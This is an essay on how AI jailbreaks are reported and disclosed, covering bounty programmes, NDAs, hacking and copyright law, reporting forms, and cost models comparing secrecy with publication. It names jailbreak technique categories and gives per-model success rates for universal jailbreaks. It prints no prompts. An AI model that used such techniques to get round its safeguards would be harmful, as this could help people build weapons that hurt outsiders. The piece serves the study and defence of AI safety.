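In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws. It pays for ways to evade an account ban and for prompt injection that takes over another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It does not pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples of excluded output are rude language and information anyone could find with a search engine, but the exclusion also covers much worse output. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

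OpenAI accepts reports of biological jailbreaks through its private programme. The terms for its GPT-5.5 round put every prompt, answer, finding and message under an NDA. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), the company now pays a base reward of up to $100,000 for an exceptional security flaw in its software, twice its reward for a universal jailbreak.

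Anthropic has a private programme for biological jailbreaks and an open one for cyber jailbreaks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had.

| Developer | Channel for a jailbreak | Payment | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private programme for biology | Up to $50,000 | NDA on everything |
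| Anthropic, biology | Private programme | Up to $35,000 | NDA, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme for Fable 5 | None | No NDA; finder and company agree when to publish |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form | None | No NDA |
| Meta | None in its vulnerability programme | None | No NDA |
| SpaceXAI | Email address for safety reports | None | No NDA |

Finders can also go to 0DIN, the bounty programme for AI flaws, which belongs to Mozilla and takes reports on any company's model.

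### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic lets participants in its biology programme reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but very little else. They need permission to discuss the test questions, the classifiers or any jailbreak, including one Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may store, use and publish their submissions indefinitely. It also uses an internal rubric to decide what each jailbreak is worth.

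The cyber programme is the HackerOne channel that Anthropic opened when Fable 5 returned in July. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without an NDA. Finders may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. This is close to the coordinated disclosure that Project Zero and others practise with software, except that there is no fixed deadline.

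Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the danger of the subject does. Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible process after a cyber jailbreak had led the government to restrict Fable 5. The timing supports their explanation, but biology also gives good reason for more secrecy. Nobody can patch instructions for making a dangerous pathogen the way a company can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model has found. That justifies keeping the model's answers secret, and probably the full prompts too. It is much harder to justify stopping a finder from ever saying that a safeguard failed and Anthropic repaired it.

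The NDAs cause another problem when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found it unclear whether a participant in either company's biology programme may warn a second developer. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to every affected AI company.

A finder who does not want to sign anything can still email Anthropic. Its general bug bounty excludes jailbreaks but gives an address for reporting them, and its disclosure policy gave a different address as of December 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that people outside the bounties have nowhere to report a weapons-related jailbreak, although a finder with only an email address cannot know whether anyone will act. They found that reports often reached the right team only through personal contacts.

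### Google's reasons and xAI's silence

Google's bounty for AI flaws defines four categories of attacks that use prompts and accepts three of them, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that introduces a shared form for reporting AI flaws. Google sends the fourth category, content violations, to other channels.

Google has given several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, quote two: a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", and preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Google has also argued that a disclosure programme does not suit such problems because they need long-term work by people from several disciplines.

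The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session makes sense for most bug bounties, which exist to stop one person from attacking another person's account. But someone who wants weapons instructions is planning to hurt people outside the session. Google is probably right that it cannot prevent every jailbreak, but Anthropic's bounties suggest that a developer can make jailbreaks much harder to find, and reports help it do so.

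Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the need for long-term work, since a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both sides could be right, because blocking a known class of attacks may take days, while training a model to resist unknown ones takes years. Google could use outside reports to block known attacks without waiting for that training to finish.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. The other option is a legal form where the user explains why the content is unlawful in their country, and Google does not promise to act on it. Neither has a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak, so Google's staff would have to work it out from the answer alone.

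Google has a practical reason to be wary of an open channel. Worthless automated reports had already overwhelmed its open-source bounty, and jailbreaks are even easier to produce in bulk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend publishing a standard for what counts as serious, which would discourage some weak reports, but someone would still have to read the rest.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for problems with its models. The report included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. This is a single report, and xAI may have acted on it without answering. Under Rain Forest Puppy's 2000 policy, a finder could publish after five working days of silence, but publishing this jailbreak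 could have helped someone build the weapon.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from responding, since a record that they knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, although it later retreated from that position. This shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but it does not explain xAI's silence, which could also be due to an understaffed safety team.

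### A study of 264 AI companies

Smaller AI companies are rarely more welcoming. For an updated version of *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao and colleagues took 264 companies from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They checked each company's website, the main bounty platforms and search engines for a way to report flaws.

They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36%. About 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address or something similar. Companies selling data science and machine learning platforms were the least likely to have a channel, and 68% of them had none. Only 8% of AI model providers had none.

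Only 48 of the 168 policies the researchers collected mentioned AI risks, so 18% of all the companies had a policy that did. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages. Two of them coded the same 100 passages separately and mostly agreed, then one coded the rest. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the problems they mentioned.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
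|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues found that policies accepted jailbreaks in three of the 11 cases where they mentioned them, or 27%. The great majority of companies did not mention jailbreaks, and some of those might still accept a report. The study covers companies' written policies as of August 2025, before the latest programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and cannot show how companies treated the reports they received.

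Companies usually accept reports of attacks that threaten their own models or their customers' data. They usually reject reports of jailbreaks, which tend to harm outsiders or the company's reputation. Piao and colleagues place Google, Meta and Anthropic among the nine strongest supporters of AI vulnerability reports, so a company can be generous towards security researchers and still reject most jailbreak reports.

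The companies gave more technical reasons for excluding AI problems of all kinds. Eight wanted proof of a real effect on security, and seven regarded the behaviour as normal for a model. Five, including Meta, objected that reports could not be reproduced. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the problem directly. These are real difficulties, but OpenAI and Anthropic deal with them in their biology programmes by setting fixed questions and requiring one method to work on every question.

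### Terms of service, hacking law and copyright

Testing a model for jailbreaks usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so the most likely penalty is losing an account. That may not matter much to a hobbyist, but it can stop a researcher's work. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the artist Reid Southen while he was documenting how closely its images resembled film stills.

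Prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is less likely. Someone who types prompts into an ordinary account is using access that the developer has granted, and since the Supreme Court's *Van Buren* ruling in 2021 it has been hard to prosecute a breach of terms alone as a federal crime. A ban increases the risk. In 2016 an appeals court held that Power Ventures had broken the act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop. A banned jailbreaker who opens a new account could face the same argument.

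It is unclear whether testing for jailbreaks counts as good-faith security research under the Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting such work. Developers who insist that jailbreaks are not security vulnerabilities avoid some unwanted reports, but they also make it harder for finders to rely on that policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a developer's safe harbour, or promise not to sue, may also fail to protect finders if it is attached to a security programme that excludes their work.

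To reduce part of their legal risk, researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201, copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks, in the rulemaking that ended in October 2024. They wanted to study bias and other failings in generative AI models, and HackerOne was among their supporters. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was important but recommended against the exemption. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts and restrictive terms, came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201, so an exemption would not remove them. The office suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to act.

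The Copyright Office's reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because an exemption from copyright law cannot force OpenAI to keep a customer. It also implies that section 1201 is not the main problem for people who only write prompts. But the office did not rule out that the law could apply to them, and a researcher who had to break a technical lock to examine a model would get no protection. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

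*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, August 2026) found that ten state bills on advanced AI regulated developers but gave no safe harbour to people who use AI in security research. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for researchers, is particularly worried about a Michigan bill that requires developers to plan for any cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model". The bill places no duty on researchers, but a developer trying to comply might well block or report legitimate testing that looks like an attack.

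A developer's safe harbour cannot protect a finder if the model's output is illegal. The clearest case is sexual imagery of children, including synthetic images. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing such images, or even sending them to the developer as evidence, may be a crime, and that few reporting systems tell finders what to do instead.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The first was a legal safe harbour, like those in software bug bounties, for people who follow normal disclosure rules. The second would protect researchers' accounts. Developers could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in support.

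For most jailbreakers, protection from bans matters more than protection from lawsuits, because bans are much more common. It is also harder to provide. Until a researcher reports a finding, their attempts to get weapons instructions look exactly like a criminal's, so the developer has to know in advance who is testing. University approval solves this for academics but does little for people like Walker, the student behind DAN, or Pliny, who works under a pseudonym.

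Before the proposal was published, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its safe harbour to some research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of company policies that mention AI, against 18% of the others. Part of the difference may be because companies with detailed policies tend to both mention AI and include a safe harbour clause.

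In 2025 Longpre and 33 other authors made a broader proposal. Its main parts, as Longpre and Appel (2025) describe them in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, are a standard report form, legal wording that developers could adopt, bounties for many kinds of flaws, and a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel argue that many researchers now report nothing or tell only one developer.

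HackerOne turned some of these ideas into standard wording in January 2026. An organisation that adopts its safe harbour for AI research agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to set aside terms of use that would forbid it. The promise covers only systems the organisation controls. Adoption is also voluntary, so the companies that finders have most reason to fear are the least likely to adopt it.

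Some finders have written their own rules, much as Rain Forest Puppy did for software. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives developers advance notice of universal jailbreaks and of the most serious weaknesses in cyber or biological safeguards. It treats most other bad behaviour by models separately, and insists on its freedom to publish research on flaws. This division is sensible because developers can act on advance notice of a universal jailbreak, while the public gains little if news that a chatbot flatters its users is delayed. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, requires a disclosure policy of this general kind under its standard for independent evaluations.

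### FLARE-AI and the twelve reporting systems

A jailbreak that works on five companies' models may need five reports, each on a different form. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure as one answer. Developers would state what their models were meant to do, finders would report departures from it, and an independent panel would settle disputes about whether something was a flaw. Hundreds of people tried some of these ideas at DEF CON, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), but the large developers have not adopted the full system.

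FLARE-AI, which many of the same researchers helped build, is more modest. Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. Three let finders stay anonymous, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations in some way. Their forms ranged from seven questions, for OpenAI's bug bounty, to 53, for one run by MITRE.

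The forms also failed to collect information that recipients needed. Developers wanted to know the exact version of a model and how the finder had accessed it, because Claude, for example, may behave differently on Anthropic's website and inside another company's product. Most forms collected only the model's name. Recipients also wanted to know whether a finder had gone public or planned to soon, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included that question. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affected both.

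FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one. Finders first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, FLARE-AI refuses the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Everyone else answers at least six questions and can answer up to 30. FLARE-AI puts the answers in a file with a standard format that a computer can sort. Finders can download the file and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so an intruder would not find a store of working jailbreaks there.

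Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC handles reports. Specialists review each report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected companies and arrange disclosure. They can also issue CVE numbers, which will help with flaws in the software around a model. Most jailbreaks fall outside the CVE catalogue, however, so it is less clear how much of the established process CERT/CC can use for them.

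FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened to the public on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues wrote then that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them. They had consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and watched researchers use early versions to report real flaws. They have not yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it cannot make a developer respond. If Barton-Cooper had sent the chemical weapons report through FLARE-AI, the main advantage would have been that CERT/CC could also have received it.

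### A clearinghouse

Developers already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, so a report to one of them may eventually help several. But finders have no part in it, and the public does not know how often members use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how often they do.

They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would do considerably more than FLARE-AI. It would verify finders' identities, accept reports year-round and grade them by a common standard. It would then warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a developer-financed fund, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took. No such body exists for AI jailbreaks, although Carnegie Mellon University notes that recent federal initiatives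 have called for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity.

The clearinghouse would let a finder warn five developers without signing five NDAs, and it would stop companies from grading their own failures or keeping them secret indefinitely. But it would have to hold detailed reports of jailbreaks that still worked, which would make it an attractive target for spies and criminals. It would also depend on money from the companies it graded. And if the slowest developer needed months to repair its model, the clearinghouse would have to either delay publication for everyone or publish while that model was still exposed. CERT/CC had the same difficulty with software vendors, and its 45-day limit worked partly because most of them could produce a patch that removed the flaw.

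Until such an institution exists, developers can make some improvements on their own. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to add exceptions to their NDAs for disclosure to governments and other affected developers. Anthropic already allows most of this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, so it could extend the same terms to biology jailbreaks while keeping the dangerous answers secret.

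## What the earlier cases predict and where the comparison fails

People who find AI jailbreaks are asking for things that software researchers took decades to win, including repair deadlines and a promise that nobody will sue them. Earlier cases give some idea of what to expect. The table compares the cases on the same six questions.

| Case | Who searched, and why | How findings spread | What the vendor did | What the law did | Could the vendor repair it? | What ended or changed it |
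|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone phreaks, 1950s to 1980s | Curious hobbyists, and people selling devices | Conference calls, newsletters, press | Monitored calls in secret, helped prosecute | Fraud convictions, state bans on devices | Only by rebuilding its signalling | A separate signalling channel |
| Bulletin boards, 1978 to 1990 | Young explorers, and people who wanted free calls | Boards and electronic newsletters | Helped prosecutors | First federal hacking laws, raids | Not a document already copied | Raids, then organised legal defence |
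| Software crackers, from 1977 | Groups competing for reputation | Disks, boards, private servers | Added copy protection | No crime without profit until 1997, then prison | No, a cracked copy stayed cracked | Raids ended some groups, and others replaced them |
| DVD, music and e-book locks, 1999 to 2002 | Researchers and owners | Websites, talks, papers | Threatened, sued, complained to the FBI | Section 1201 | Not on discs already sold | Some researchers kept quiet, but copies stayed online |
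| iPhone jailbreakers, from 2007 | Owners who wanted more apps | Free public tools | Patched, hired, later paid | Exemption from 2010 | Usually within weeks, but not in the chip | Better security, private buyers, less demand |
| Full disclosure lists, from 1993 | Administrators and researchers who wanted patches | Open mailing lists | Objected, then wrote reporting rules | Gave finders little protection | Yes, but users were slow to install patches | Deadlines |
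| Bug bounties, from 1995 | Researchers, for money and credit | Private reports | Paid, often in return for silence | US prosecutors stepped back in 2022 | Usually, but more slowly than flaws arrived in 2026 | AI tools, shorter deadlines |
| Public AI jailbreaks, from 2022 | Curious users, later some criminals | Reddit, Discord, X | Blocked prompts, added classifiers | Little so far | Particular methods only | Continues, partly in private groups |
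| AI contests and bounties, from 2023 | Specialists and newcomers | Reports to developers, some published | Paid up to $50,000 | Little, as contracts set the rules | Often, for known methods | Continues |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Researchers at Amazon | A private report that reached officials | Switched the model off, trained a classifier | Export controls for 18 days | Over 99% of uses of one technique | Severity scales |

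How the earlier cases ended depended more on whether the vendor could fix the flaw than on legal action. AT&T ended the use of blue boxes by moving its signals, and Apple's stronger security made public jailbreaks rare. Prosecutors spent decades breaking up cracking groups, but cracking continued.

These cases are a biased sample. Most are well known because somebody's secret got out. If a phone company had silenced the only person who knew about a flaw, there would be no history of it. The record therefore probably exaggerates how often suppression fails. Ten cases also cannot establish a rule, but they suggest five predictions that events in AI could contradict.

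### Suppression fails while the design flaw remains

AT&T prosecuted phreaks for years while the tones they used to make free calls kept working. A court made 2600 magazine take down DeCSS, but other sites kept their copies. Sony's lawsuit stopped George Hotz from publishing the PlayStation key, but the key stayed public. In each case, legal action restrained particular people and left the flaw available to everyone else.

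AI jailbreaking has followed the same pattern so far. Reddit banned its largest jailbreaking forum in December 2025, and members moved to Discord. Seven months later, FAR.AI built working jailbreaks partly from techniques it had found in public forums and code repositories. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that anyone could find such material in about fifteen minutes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing safeguards, Xander Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every model it had tried, but said that models had become harder to break. He attributed this to developers' effort and investment rather than to smarter models.

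The prediction would be wrong if a ban on publishing jailbreaks made jailbreaking much harder while the safeguards stayed the same. Hosted models cannot provide a clean test because developers keep changing them, but an old open-weight model could, since its files never change. If newcomers could no longer jailbreak such a model after the forums closed, suppression would have worked.

### The law hits finders first and protects some of them later

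The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was 36 years old when the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers. Section 1201 was law for 17 years before it got a broad exemption for security research. In the meantime, Dmitry Sklyarov spent three weeks in custody, and Niels Ferguson did not publish his attack on Intel's video protection.

AI jailbreaking has not followed this order. Walker, Alex Albert and Pliny the Prompter all published openly, and there are no reports of charges against any of them. The most forceful legal action so far, the order on Fable 5, applied to the developer. The ten state bills that Disclose.io reviewed also regulate developers.

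One likely reason is that AT&T and the film studios were victims who could complain to the authorities. An AI developer has accepted the jailbreaker as a customer and can close the account. Terms of use and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) have partly replaced criminal law as a way to control this behavior.

AI would again follow the pattern of the earlier cases if someone were prosecuted for testing a model in good faith and an exemption followed some years later. The prediction fails if legislators protect researchers before any of them has been prosecuted.

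### Reporting channels follow crises

The Pentagon's research agency announced CERT/CC about a month after the Morris worm, and Netscape offered its first bounty weeks after two students broke its encryption. Similarly, Anthropic opened a public channel for cyber jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned from its suspension.

But Anthropic had already started a jailbreak bounty in August 2024, and OpenAI followed with one for biology in July 2025. Both companies wanted specialists to test new safeguards against foreseeable dangers, and neither was responding to a disaster.

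A narrower prediction fits better: companies start private programmes when they expect trouble and public ones after they have had it. For AI jailbreaks, the only evidence that public programmes follow trouble is Fable 5. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could provide the next test, since none of them accepted jailbreaks through a vulnerability programme in August 2026. If they start accepting them without an incident or a legal order, crises matter less than the older cases suggest.

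### Public releases decline as exploits get harder and dearer

Free iPhone jailbreaks became rare as Apple's security improved and private buyers offered millions. If AI develops the same way, free jailbreaks should disappear first for the best-defended models.

By July 2026 the differences between models were already large. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) divides known jailbreaks into 67 techniques, such as a fictional setting, a false claim of authority or an encoding. A program could combine these in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They called a combination universal if it got usable answers to at least three-quarters of 72 harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

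| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating the actual cost of an attack. The zeros do not show that the two strongest models are secure. Even if three in every thousand combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which can be particularly effective against strong models.

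Jailbreaks have therefore become much harder to find for some models, but there is little sign yet that their price has risen. OpenAI's top reward is $50,000, and Pliny knew of no government buyers in 2024. Pliny was still announcing jailbreaks soon after each release in 2026, although Anthropic disputed the one for Fable 5.

The prediction fails if people keep publishing universal jailbreaks of the best-defended models for free, no matter how hard the jailbreaks become to find. If people stop, it may be hard to tell why, because they might have sold their jailbreaks, signed NDAs or moved to private groups.

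### Bounties bring reports and silence

This prediction has held most clearly in AI. By 2018, most software companies' HackerOne programmes were private, and Uber had used its bounty programme to hide a breach. Anthropic has learned a good deal from paid jailbreakers, but its biology programme requires them to keep quiet even after a fix. OpenAI has announced new rounds of its own bounty programme without giving the results of earlier ones.

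Paying people to find jailbreaks does not always keep the results private. Gray Swan pays contestants and publishes success rates, and entrants in OpenAI's contest for its open-weight model published their methods. The prediction would fail if developers' paid programmes generally let finders publish after a fix. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks allows this, but it doesn't pay finders.

### Are classifiers a separate channel?

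AT&T's repair worked because it put callers' voices and the network's commands on separate channels. In his blog essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), Bruce Schneier argued that language models have the flaw AT&T removed, since they take in data and commands together. One person had talked a car dealer's chatbot into selling a car for $1. Schneier thought that developers could easily block any particular attack once they knew about it, but that nobody could block the endless variations as a class. CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency team, was still making the telephone comparison in December 2025.

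Schneier did not expect AI developers to copy AT&T's repair soon by separating data from commands. A language model is useful because the text it reads changes what it does, so the separation would remove much of its value. He expected piecemeal defences instead, including extra models trained to recognise attacks, which would themselves need protection. He did think a researcher might one day find a way to separate the two.

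The telephone comparison fits prompt injection better than jailbreaking. A model that could reliably distinguish its user's words from a stranger's would be much safer from prompt injection. But a jailbreaker is usually the user, who is entitled to give instructions, and even a perfect record of who wrote each word would not show whether a chemistry question was dangerous. AT&T had an easier problem because callers had no legitimate reason to send control tones.

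Safety classifiers are separate systems, but they do not create a separate channel, so a jailbreaker can try to write something that gets past both the classifier and the model. Classifiers most resemble the telephone network equipment that detected suspicious tones, although a classifier can also stop an answer before the user sees it. Anthropic's newest system also reads the model's internal activity. Users cannot write to that activity directly, which probably makes an attack harder, but their words still influence it.

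Restricting who can use a model comes closer to what AT&T did. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to approved users, access depended on who the user was, and no prompt could change that. Schneier included access controls among the piecemeal defences. They prevent everyone without approval from using the model for legitimate purposes, and they do little about an approved user who turns out to be dishonest.

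### Repairs, victims and automated search

The telephone network took years to repair, and Code Red spread through servers whose owners had not installed a patch released a month earlier. A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once within days, which removes the delay in installing patches that most helped the worms spread.

But a software patch normally removes the flaw, while a change to a model often blocks only some ways of exploiting it. Timm and colleagues usually rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the widely shared versions. The underlying ideas still worked on the weaker models. Repairs can also be uneven across fields. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields the newer model had about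 as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, warns that a single fixed text can get the model to comply with many harmful requests, and that once someone shares that text, people can misuse existing copies of the model indefinitely. Older iPhone chips had a similarly permanent flaw, but those phones wore out and Apple stopped supporting them. A model's files do not wear out, though people may lose interest when a better model appears. However, attackers can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so a new jailbreak may add little to what they can already do.

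Jailbreaks also differ in whom they hurt. A flaw in a web server mostly endangered its owner and users, and a public warning let the owner install a patch, switch the server off or complain to the vendor. Someone attacked with a weapon designed on a jailbroken chatbot may never have used the chatbot, and could have done nothing with a warning. Full disclosure pressured software vendors largely through their customers, so it should work less well on AI developers unless journalists, investors or officials apply that pressure instead.

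Finally, automated search may replace many of the people who look for jailbreaks. Phreaks, crackers and Bugtraq subscribers all depended on other people for ideas and recognition, which is how their norms spread. FAR.AI's program combined techniques at random, and about one in 16 combinations was a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5. But people had devised those techniques, and the combinations the expert chose succeeded 12 times as often on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

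If programs catch up, disclosure norms will cover a smaller share of the jailbreaks that exist, because a criminal group running its own search has no reason to tell anyone. Developers will also benefit, because they can run the same searches before releasing a model.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), treated disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret as two gambles. If a finder discloses a flaw, attackers do some amount of damage before everyone has patched, which he called C_pub. If the finder says nothing, there is no damage unless someone else finds the flaw, which happens with probability p. Rescorla assumed the worst, that this person is always an attacker. The attacker then does extra damage in private, C_priv, before the flaw becomes public and C_pub follows anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected damage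 only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If p is 0.15, the private attacks would have to do more than 5.7 times as much damage as the public ones. Rescorla thought this unlikely, because few attackers know about a flaw while it is private.

He had no direct measure of p, so he looked at whether programs were running out of flaws. If a program has only a few left, two people will probably find the same one, but if it has thousands, they probably won't. He found 1,391 datable flaws in a public database. On the reading most favourable to disclosure, half of the flaws in a program came to light within about 2.5 years. The data were also consistent with programs not running out of flaws at all, which would make p tiny.

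This method assumes that people find flaws in random order. A programmer objected on a mailing list that others would tend to find the same flaws he did, and Rescorla (2004) agreed that rediscovery was an open question.

Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritise security. People reported 140 flaws over 7.5 years, 87 of which had been there from the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, but half of the flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both products became more secure with age. Finding flaws evidently does use up the supply, which Rescorla had doubted, but at roughly the slow pace of his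 most favourable estimate.

Later researchers counted rediscoveries directly. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Typically, outsiders had found and disclosed 0.87% of the underlying flaws after 90 days and 5.76% after a year. Over all 14 years, they found and disclosed 40%. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

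Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher figures by counting serious flaws that two parties had reported before the public knew about them. The rediscovery rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 12.7% overall. These figures replaced the earlier 15% to 20% in October 2017, after the researchers found that some apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were duplicates generated by Google's own testing software.

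Neither study could include attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet, the case that matters most to someone deciding whether to disclose, so both figures may be too low. But browsers and phones attract far more researchers than most software, so the rates Herr and colleagues found may be too high for an obscure program.

Their data also show that rediscoveries cluster in time. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% came within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google engineer and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. Perhaps new tools or research trends lead several people to examine the same code at once. All of these studies predate the AI tools that have since made rediscovery more likely.

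### Counting attacker-days

A simple model can use these rates to make a rough comparison of secrecy and publication. An attacker-day is a day on which attackers can use a flaw. If the finder says nothing, there will be r × T attacker-days on average, where r is the chance that attackers already have the flaw and T is the number of days it would stay open. Immediate publication gives the flaw to everyone, so the number of attacker-days is the number of days until there is a fix.

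If r is 0.15, which is within the range Herr and colleagues found, and T is 365, secrecy results in about 55 attacker-days (0.15 × 365). Publication is therefore better only if it brings a fix within 55 days. The limit would be 21 days with RAND's yearly rate and 80 days with the rate for Android.

The model overstates the benefit of publication because it treats a flaw discovered at any point in the year as if the attacker had it all year. An attacker who finds a flaw in June cannot have used it since January. If discoveries were spread evenly over the year, the 55 days would shrink to about 27. The bunching of discoveries in Chrome and Android suggests a smaller reduction.

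Private reporting with a deadline does better here than either secrecy or publication. If the vendor takes 90 days to fix the flaw, the exposure is 0.15 × 90, or 13.5 attacker-days. With publication, the vendor would have to fix the flaw within two weeks to keep exposure below that. The Carnegie Mellon researchers estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by about 29 days, so the fix would still take about 61 days.

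The numbers for a jailbreak of a hosted model are different, and all of them are assumptions because the rediscovery studies cover only software. Suppose jailbreaks are easy to rediscover, so r is 0.8, and the model stays in use for 365 days. Suppose also that the developer blocks a reported jailbreak in two days, but 30% of uses continue because people reword the prompt. Publication then results in two full days plus 30% of the remaining 363, or about 111 attacker-days. Secrecy results in 0.8 × 365, or 292 attacker-days.

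Publication is now much better than secrecy, but a private report is better still if the developer acts on it. Rescorla noted that the calculation changes when a vendor can fix a flaw without disclosing it, and the developer of a hosted model can do that. Only attackers who already had the jailbreak would benefit from the two days and the surviving variants, so the harm is 0.8 × 111, or 89. The table also includes a case in which the developer ignores the report and the finder publishes after 14 days, as well as results for a jailbreak that is hard to rediscover.

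| What the finder does | Attacker-days if r = 0.8 | Attacker-days if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 292 | 37 |
| Publishes at once | 111 | 111 |
| Reports privately, and the developer acts in two days | 89 | 11 |
| Reports privately, gets no answer, publishes after 14 days | 118 | 108 |

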